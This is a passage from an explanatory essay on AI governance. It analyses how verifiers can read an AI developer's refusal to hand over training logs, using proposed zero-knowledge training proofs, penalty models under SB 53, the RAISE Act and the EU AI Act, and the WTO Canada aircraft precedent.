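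Under their proposal, the developer publishes hashes of its architecture, training data and starting weights before the run begins. During the run, it publishes hashes of selected intermediate results. The auditor's network taps hash the traffic between machines, because a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. After both sets of hashes are fixed, the auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns that step from stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the result matches the published hashes and the traffic. The developer could use the same system to prove that a run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the architecture.

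Nobody has built the complete system, so most of its promised performance is a target.

| | Existing results | Target or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Making training reproducible | 1.6–8.2% overhead, 7 billion weights, 8 chips | Similar overhead for 405 billion weights |
| Proving training | One step of light fine-tuning on a 13-billion-weight model, about 250 seconds (an earlier system) | Random steps from a full run of 100 billion to 1 trillion weights |
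| Total overhead for the developer | Not measured | About 2–10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run |
| Working proof of concept | None | About 36 months |

The overhead estimate excludes proof generation. It also assumes a way of dividing the model among chips that is relatively easy to make reproducible. Another common method would lose 64 to 89 percent of its communication speed with current software, and the proposed solution is to write new code.

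The proposal doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It also leaves out runs spread over several data centers. Many frontier developers use at least one of these methods. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say each could be added without a redesign, and list 13 open problems for other researchers.

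Even a finished system couldn't settle a dispute over a run that took place before anyone installed the taps. A developer that can't produce a proof for such a run hasn't refused anything. The parties would have to install taps in advance at every site with enough chips to break the limit, and the system still wouldn't cover undeclared sites.

### When a refusal still proves little

The figure of 94 percent depends on how likely developers think the channel is to leak. If engineers estimate a 2 percent chance of a leak but compliant developers still expect 10 percent, 37 percent of those developers refuse, as before. The posterior should then be 23 percent, and a verifier that uses the engineers' estimate will wrongly accuse hundreds of developers. Publishing the code, as Anthropic did with FlashProve, lets developers look for flaws themselves. A trial with old or worthless files would also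 help them judge the risk realistically before they expose their best secrets to it.

A safe channel can also be too expensive to use. Suppose the chance of a leak is 2 percent, but producing the evidence costs every developer $500 million. About 8 percent of compliant developers then refuse, and the posterior falls from 94 to 58 percent. The expense depends heavily on how much evidence the verifier demands. Anthropic spent up to $3 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, judging by its stock-market filing. At FlashProve's rate of 72 times the normal GPU time, proving every reply would have cost more than $200 billion, but proving one in 10,000 about $21 million. Expense is an obvious innocent reason for refusing to prove every reply, but not for refusing to prove a small sample.

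Sometimes a developer can't use the verification tool it is offered. A company that trains on TPUs can't use an attestation that exists only for Nvidia chips, and one that trains mixture-of-experts models couldn't use the proposed training proofs in their present form. In other cases, a developer can easily accept because the tool doesn't address the suspected violation. A developer hiding an illegal training run can safely volunteer a proof of inference, just as it can share the logs of its declared runs.

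These difficulties will often affect only some developers. Suppose the new channel works for 90 percent of compliant developers, whose mean secrecy cost falls to $200 million. The other 10 percent can't use it or don't trust it, so their mean cost stays at $1 billion. About five of the 810 developers in the larger group refuse, as do about 33 of the 90 in the smaller group. That makes 39 innocent refusals, after rounding, alongside 100 from violators, so the posterior probability that a refuser is a violator is 72 percent. It would reach 90 percent only if the channel left out no more than 14 of the 900 compliant developers.

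If the verifier can tell which developers the channel doesn't suit, it can judge them separately. If violators are equally common in both groups, a refusal still implies a 94 percent chance of a violation for a developer that could have used the channel, and 23 percent for one that couldn't. The verifier can easily check chip type but not distrust, which any violator can claim. Violators might also buy unsupported chips to gain an excuse. An agreement could prevent this by requiring developers to use supported chips for any run near the limit.

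Offering two channels with different weaknesses may work better than perfecting one. Suppose 10 percent of compliant developers can't accept a trusted execution environment and 10 percent can't accept a sealed audit room. If the two problems are unrelated, only 1 percent, or about nine of the 900 compliant developers, refuse both, and the posterior probability that a refuser is in violation rises from 72 to 91 percent. If the same developers reject both because they distrust the verifier itself, the second channel adds nothing and the posterior stays at 72 percent. In that case, the verifier can invite them to propose their own channel. A compliant developer should be able to suggest one that would expose a violation, which a violator can't safely do.

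## Setting the penalty for refusal

If too many compliant developers still refuse after a verifier has reduced the harm of disclosure as far as it can, the verifier can raise the refusal penalty, L. A larger penalty persuades more compliant developers to disclose, so the remaining refusals are more likely to come from violators. But it burdens compliant developers, who must either expose their secrets or accept the penalty.

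### What the penalty costs compliant developers

A compliant developer accepts whichever loss is smaller, its secrecy cost or the penalty. If secrecy costs are exponentially distributed with mean m, the average loss is

average burden = m(1 − e^(−L/m))

In the base case, where m and L are both $1 billion, the average burden is $632 million. To meet a 90 percent standard of proof in this case, the verifier needs an innocent refusal rate of 1/81, which requires a penalty of m × ln 81, or about $4.4 billion. That penalty raises the average burden to about $990 million. The average burden can't exceed m, because a developer can always disclose instead.

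| Refusal penalty (L) | Innocent refusals among 900 compliant developers | Posterior after a refusal | Average loss from disclosing | Average penalty paid | Average burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 331 | 23% | $264 million | $368 million | $632 million |
| $2.2 billion | 100 | 50% | $645 million | $244 million | $889 million |
| $3.3 billion | 33 | 75% | $841 million | $122 million | $963 million |
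| $4.4 billion | 11 | 90% | $933 million | $54 million | $988 million |

From the first row to the last, the average burden rises by little more than half, but losses from disclosure rise by a factor of three and a half. A fine at least goes to the public, while a leaked secret mostly benefits a rival or a thief. The burden also falls unevenly, since the 11 developers in the last row each pay $4.4 billion without having broken a rule. A safer channel that cut the mean secrecy cost to $200 million would give a posterior of 94 percent with a penalty of $1 billion and an average burden of about $199 million.

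These figures assume that every violator refuses, which makes sense only if a proven violation costs more than a refusal. Suppose a proven violation costs $2 billion, a refusal costs $5 billion, and violators have the same secrecy costs as everyone else. A violator then refuses only if its secrecy cost is above $3 billion. About five of the 100 violators refuse, along with six compliant developers, so the posterior is 45 percent, the same as with a refusal penalty of $2 billion. Raising the penalty above $2 billion reduces refusals by violators and compliant developers in the same proportion, so a refusal is no stronger evidence of a violation. But the verifier has less need of that evidence, because the other 95 violators have handed over data that proves their violations.

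### Fines under current law

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws place most of their duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new model, send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report serious incidents. Neither law requires them to hand over weights, architectures or training logs.

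AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation for missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's maximum was originally $10 million, according to an analysis for the State Assembly, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York reduced its fines from $10 million and $30 million.

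Both laws also let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers need no advance permission, as has been the case for redactions in American securities filings since 2019. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Investigators could later use that text to check whether the redactions were honest, but neither law sets out a routine procedure for officials to do so.

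Suppose a state extended its $1 million fine to cover refusing a demand for training logs, and a developer lost nothing else by refusing. With a mean secrecy cost of $1 billion, 99.9 percent of compliant developers would refuse. The verifier would receive 999 refusals from 1,000 developers, and each refusal would raise the probability that the developer had committed a violation from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. Under New York's higher rate for repeated violations, a developer would have to commit 334 violations before the maximum fines added up to $1 billion.

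Small fines can be adequate for less sensitive information. The RAISE Act requires large developers to file a statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and officials can fine them $1,000 for each day it is missing. Few honest companies would pay even that to keep an address private. The right penalty depends on the record being withheld, because a single fine for every record will be too small for some and needlessly large for others.

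The European Union's AI Act fits the dispute over the undeclared run much more closely. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the fine when a provider of general-purpose models intentionally or negligently ignores a request for documents or information, gives misleading answers, or withholds access to a model. The same maximum applies to breaking the act's other rules for these models, so a violator could not expect confessing to lower it.

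Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Business secrecy affects whom the Commission may later show the material to, but the regulation does not list it as a reason to withhold material from the Commission itself. If a company does not substantiate a confidentiality claim by the deadline, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

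Outside experts who conduct evaluations must keep what they see confidential and follow security procedures, which should reduce the secrecy cost. The Commission can also order a developer to turn off any logging of the Commission's access to the model, which may increase that cost. Turning off logging protects the integrity of a test, but it conflicts with Daley's requirement that the inspected party be able to check what the inspectors collected.

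A developer with annual revenue of about $67 billion, the pace of Anthropic's third quarter, could face a maximum fine of about $2 billion. If developers with a mean secrecy cost of $1 billion expected to pay that much, 14 percent of the compliant ones would refuse and the posterior would be 45 percent. But the fine must be proportionate, and developers may doubt that the Commission will impose it. If they expected the Commission to fine half of those that refuse, at a quarter of the maximum, the expected penalty L would be only $250 million. About 78 percent of compliant developers would then refuse, and the posterior would be 12 or 13 percent.

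Linking the fine to turnover helps if the companies with the largest sales also have the most valuable secrets. It fails for a company that has raised billions to train its first model but has sold nothing. The maximum fine for that company is €15 million, which gives it little more reason to disclose than the state fines would.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. If a fifth of the $67 billion came from Europe, a two-month ban would cost the developer more than $2 billion in sales. However, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, so a refusal might not be enough by itself.

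The Commission has started with requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Answering such questions is probably much less damaging to developers than handing over model weights, so even full cooperation would be little evidence of how they would respond to a demand for their most valuable files.

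### Penalties that grow with suspicion

A law can fix a fine in advance, but much of what a developer loses by refusing depends on how guilty it looks. Customers may leave, chip makers may stop selling to it, and governments may impose sanctions. Let K be the total loss if everyone were certain that the developer had broken the rules, and suppose that the loss from refusing is K times the posterior, which is the probability people assign to a violation after seeing the refusal. If people think the developer is 25 percent likely to be a violator, it loses a quarter of K.

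As with the lenient and harsh policies described earlier, more than one posterior can then prove accurate. Suppose the prior is 10 percent, the mean secrecy cost m is $1 billion and K is about $4.4 billion, so that K/m = ln 81.

| Posterior that people expect | Resulting penalty | Innocent refusal rate | Refusals (innocent + guilty) | Actual posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.1 billion | 1/3 | 300 + 100 | 25% |
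| 50% | $2.2 billion | 1/9 | 100 + 100 | 50% |
| 75% | $3.3 billion | 1/27 | 33 + 100 | 75% |

In each row, people's expectation turns out to be accurate. The developers, their secrets and the number of violations are the same throughout, but the chance that a refusing developer has committed a violation is 25, 50 or 75 percent, depending on the row. The average burden on compliant developers also varies, from $667 million in the first row to $963 million in the last.

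The 50 percent reading is unlikely to last. If people mistakenly expect 51 percent, the slightly larger penalty deters some innocent refusals, and the actual posterior becomes about 51.1 percent. As people learn this, they raise their estimate, which deters more innocent refusals and pushes the posterior toward 75 percent. A small mistake in the other direction eventually lowers the posterior to 25 percent. Near 25 and 75 percent, an error of one point moves the actual posterior by only about 0.8 points, so mistakes shrink.

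In this example, a lenient and a strict reading of refusal are both possible only if K is between roughly $4.33 billion and $4.51 billion. Below that range only the lenient reading is possible, and above it only the strict one. The range is much wider when violations are rare. With a prior of 1 percent and the same mean secrecy cost, it runs from about $7.4 billion to $37 billion. If K is then $10 billion, a refusal can consistently imply either a 1.1 percent or a 99.5 percent chance of a violation, with an unstable reading between them at about 43 percent. Nine in ten compliant developers refuse in the first case, where refusal raises little suspicion, but almost none risk it in the second.

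The parties can remove this uncertainty by fixing the penalty. Suppose an agreement commits every member to the same response to a refusal, such as suspending chip sales for a set period, and this costs the developer $3.3 billion regardless of what people believe. Then the only consistent posterior in the first example is 75 percent.

Adding a small fixed fine to a penalty based on suspicion can sometimes have the same effect. In the first example, a $50 million fine eliminates the two lower readings and leaves one at 79 percent. The fine deters a few innocent refusals, so the remaining refusals look worse, which raises the penalty and deters more of them. But when the prior is 1 percent and K is $10 billion, the fixed fine must exceed about $1.4 billion to eliminate the lenient reading.

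An announcement might also work, if everyone who reacts to refusals believes it. The verifier could state before its first request how it will interpret a refusal, and then publish how many developers refuse. Without an announcement, Farrell's test for choosing among equilibria favors the lenient reading. The verifier should announce a posterior that will prove accurate. If it announced 90 percent in the first example, 17 compliant developers would still refuse and the actual posterior would be 85 percent. As people noticed the difference, their estimates would drift down to 75 percent.

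The developer should also know the penalty before it decides whether to refuse. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires each request for model access to include its purpose, its deadline and the fines for failing to provide access. The developer then knows the fixed part of its loss, but it still has to guess how customers and other governments will react.

### The value that disclosure destroys

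One argument against forcing disclosure is that it makes firms poorer as a group, as it does in the cost model. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter summarize a finding by Verrecchia in *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* that investors who don't mind risk prefer firms to commit in advance never to disclose. But once a firm knows its own value, investors prefer that it disclose good news.

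Unlike these investors, a verifier can use the information to stop a violation, but that benefit has to justify the cost. Raising the penalty from $1 billion to $4.4 billion in the base case prevents about 320 innocent refusals, but it increases the 900 compliant developers' expected losses from disclosure by about $600 billion. With 100 violators, the larger penalty would have to add $6 billion in enforcement benefits per violator to offset those losses.

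The verifier could instead accept the 320 refusals and investigate each one for $10 million, at a total cost of $3.2 billion. This option is the strongest practical reason to keep the penalty moderate, but it depends on the investigation settling the question without exposing the same secrets. If inspectors could clear a developer only by reading its full logs, the investigation would expose nearly as much as the disclosure it replaced.

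A larger penalty may also prevent violations. A developer that expects to gain $3 billion from an illegal run, and knows that the verifier will ask for its logs, would go ahead if refusing cost $1 billion but not if it cost $4.4 billion. When deterrence works, each remaining refusal is weaker evidence of a violation, even though the policy is more effective. If half of the 100 violators decided to comply, about 12 innocent refusals would accompany 50 guilty ones, and the posterior would fall from 90 to 81 percent.

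### Penalizing hidden violations instead

A verifier can also leave silence unpunished and punish violators severely if someone later exposes what they hid. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm whose value switches between high and low. The firm must pay to prove good news but can admit bad news for free. When the firm's value is low, outsiders may discover this at any moment, and the manager then faces an expected fine for having concealed it.

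If the expected fine is large enough, managers sometimes admit bad news before anyone finds it. Silence then becomes a mildly good sign, so firms with good news can save the cost of proving it. Marinovic and Varas conclude that a harsher legal environment may be an efficient way to spread information where secrets are valuable. They give the example of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which four employees had reported to the government and which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion over claims that included withholding safety data on a diabetes drug.

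Suppose an AI developer that conceals a prohibited training run has a 30 percent chance of being caught and paying a $10 billion penalty, while one that reports its own violation pays $2 billion. Concealment costs $3 billion on average, so a violator does better to confess. If 100 of 1,000 developers are violators and 80 of them confess, 20 violators remain among the 920 silent developers. The chance that a silent developer is a violator is then about 2 percent, even though the 900 compliant developers have disclosed nothing.

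Some concealment always remains in the model. If every firm with bad news confessed, outsiders would take silence as proof of good news, so firms with bad news would want to stay silent. When exposure depends on whistle-blowers seeking a reward, they would also have no reason to investigate if no firm were hiding anything.

The approach relies on a realistic chance of exposure. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks or violations, though its own fines are too small to make a developer with a billion-dollar secret confess. A hidden run that only a few loyal engineers know about might have a 5 percent chance of exposure. At those odds, a violator would prefer to confess, at a cost of $2 billion, only if the penalty exceeded $40 billion, and few companies could pay that much.

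### Does a right to silence protect the innocent?

Stein and Seidmann argue that punishing silence can harm innocent people who speak. Suppose the police question 100 suspects, 40 of them guilty. Of the 60 innocent suspects, 40 can prove their accounts, and 20 tell a true story that nobody can confirm. If courts treat silence as guilt and all 40 guilty suspects invent stories, the courts hear 60 unconfirmed stories, two thirds of them false, which gives them reason to doubt the 20 true ones.

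A right to silence gives the guilty a safer choice than lying, because a witness might contradict a false story. If 35 of the 40 guilty suspects stay silent, the courts hear only 25 unconfirmed stories, and 20 of them are true, so the innocent suspects benefit from the right even though they don't use it.

*The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) presents a formal model in which suspects don't know what witnesses have told the police. In the model, the right can reduce wrongful convictions of innocent suspects who tell the truth. It may also lower the overall conviction rate without changing how often suspects confess, so protecting the innocent can mean convicting fewer guilty suspects.

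The argument does not apply well to a demand for complete, tamper-evident logs, because such logs clear a compliant developer whatever the violators do. Abolishing the penalty would mainly increase the number of developers who refuse. Every compliant developer with any secrecy cost would then refuse, and a refusal would leave the probability of a violation at its prior.

Suppose the verifier accepts a written summary that it cannot fully check in place of the logs, and punishes only developers that provide neither. The 331 compliant developers that refused in the base case now send honest summaries, and the 100 violators send false ones. About 23 percent of the summaries are false, so the honest developers look as suspicious as they did when they refused.

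If the verifier instead allowed silence and punished false summaries heavily, most violators might prefer to say nothing. If 90 of them stayed silent, only ten of the remaining 341 summaries, or 3 percent, would be false. A right to silence would then protect compliant developers with valuable secrets, because they could reveal little in their answers and still be credible.

However, nearly all the silent developers would then be violators, and the arrangement lasts only if nobody acts on that fact. A judge can tell a jury to ignore a defendant's silence, but a treaty can't make a government ignore a developer's silence when deciding whether to export chips. Once silence exposes violators, they have reason to submit false summaries again.

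The verifier can get part of the benefit by penalizing lies more than silence. If it has a 25 percent chance of catching a false summary, and the penalty for refusing is $1 billion, a violator prefers silence only if being caught lying costs more than $4 billion. Current laws don't build in this difference. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request as for answering it misleadingly, and SB 53 has the same $1 million limit for a missing document as for a false statement. Officials could still fine lies more heavily within those limits.

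### The Canada aircraft case

International trade law has a precedent for a government withholding commercial secrets from a tribunal. In the late 1990s, Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Canada was illegally subsidizing exports of regional aircraft. Part of the dispute concerned loans from Canada's export credit agency for a deal with the airline ASA. The loans would count as a subsidy only if their terms were better than the market would offer. The panel hearing the case asked Canada for the terms, and Canada refused to provide them.

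Canada defended its refusal by arguing that Brazil first had to present enough evidence to win if Canada offered no answer, and that the panel's procedures didn't adequately protect confidential business information. In August 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body, which reviewed panels' legal rulings, rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a panel may need information to judge the evidence it already has, and that a government that could decide for itself when to answer would control the investigation.

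Canada's confidentiality argument failed largely because of its own conduct. Canada had proposed the procedures, and the panel had adopted them with one change that Brazil requested. Canada then joined Brazil in asking the Appellate Body to use the same procedures for the appeal. The Appellate Body found this request "a curious one" from a government that considered the procedures inadequate.

An AI verifier could use the same sequence, agreeing on protections with the developer before asking for the records. A developer that then rejects protections it helped design has fewer innocent reasons to refuse. If this reduced the refusal rate among innocent developers from 37 to 5 percent, a refusal would raise the probability of a violation from 10 percent to 69 percent, instead of to 23 percent. The verifier should still allow for new facts that could justify a refusal, such as a break-in at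 its offices after the developer agreed to the protections.

The Appellate Body also said that a panel may not conclude that withheld information would have hurt the party withholding it simply to penalize the refusal. The facts as a whole must reasonably support that conclusion. The Appellate Body first noted that the terms were relevant and not public, and that Canada had never denied having them. An AI verifier should ask similar questions about training logs, since a refusal is weak evidence if the developer no longer has the file or if the file would not have shown the suspected violation.

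Brazil nevertheless lost on this point. The panel had declined to infer a subsidy because Brazil had not tried to show that the ASA loans were cheaper than market loans. The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" that the withheld terms were damaging to Canada, but it found no legal error in the panel's caution and upheld the decision. Even when innocent parties rarely refuse, a refusal needs other evidence to support it. If they refuse 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises a prior probability of 1 percent to only 17 percent, but it raises a prior of 30 percent to 90 percent.

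Canada had a duty to answer, but no penalty was attached. It broke the duty, kept the terms of the loans secret and avoided an adverse finding on them. The Appellate Body said that Brazil could bring another complaint and request the information again, which would have meant more delay. It also advised panels to warn parties during a case that a refusal may lead to adverse inferences. But because panels don't have to draw those inferences, governments can't be sure what the consequences of a refusal will be.

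An annex to the WTO's subsidies agreement already set a stricter rule for a different kind of subsidy dispute. Under that rule, a panel "should draw adverse inferences" when a party does not cooperate in gathering information. The panel must first consider advice on whether the requests were reasonable and whether the parties tried to comply. An AI agreement could adopt this rule and add a fixed fine. A developer would then know that refusing a narrow request made through an agreed channel would bring both an adverse inference and the fine. If it refused an unnecessary demand for a copy of its weights, it could challenge the demand as unreasonable.
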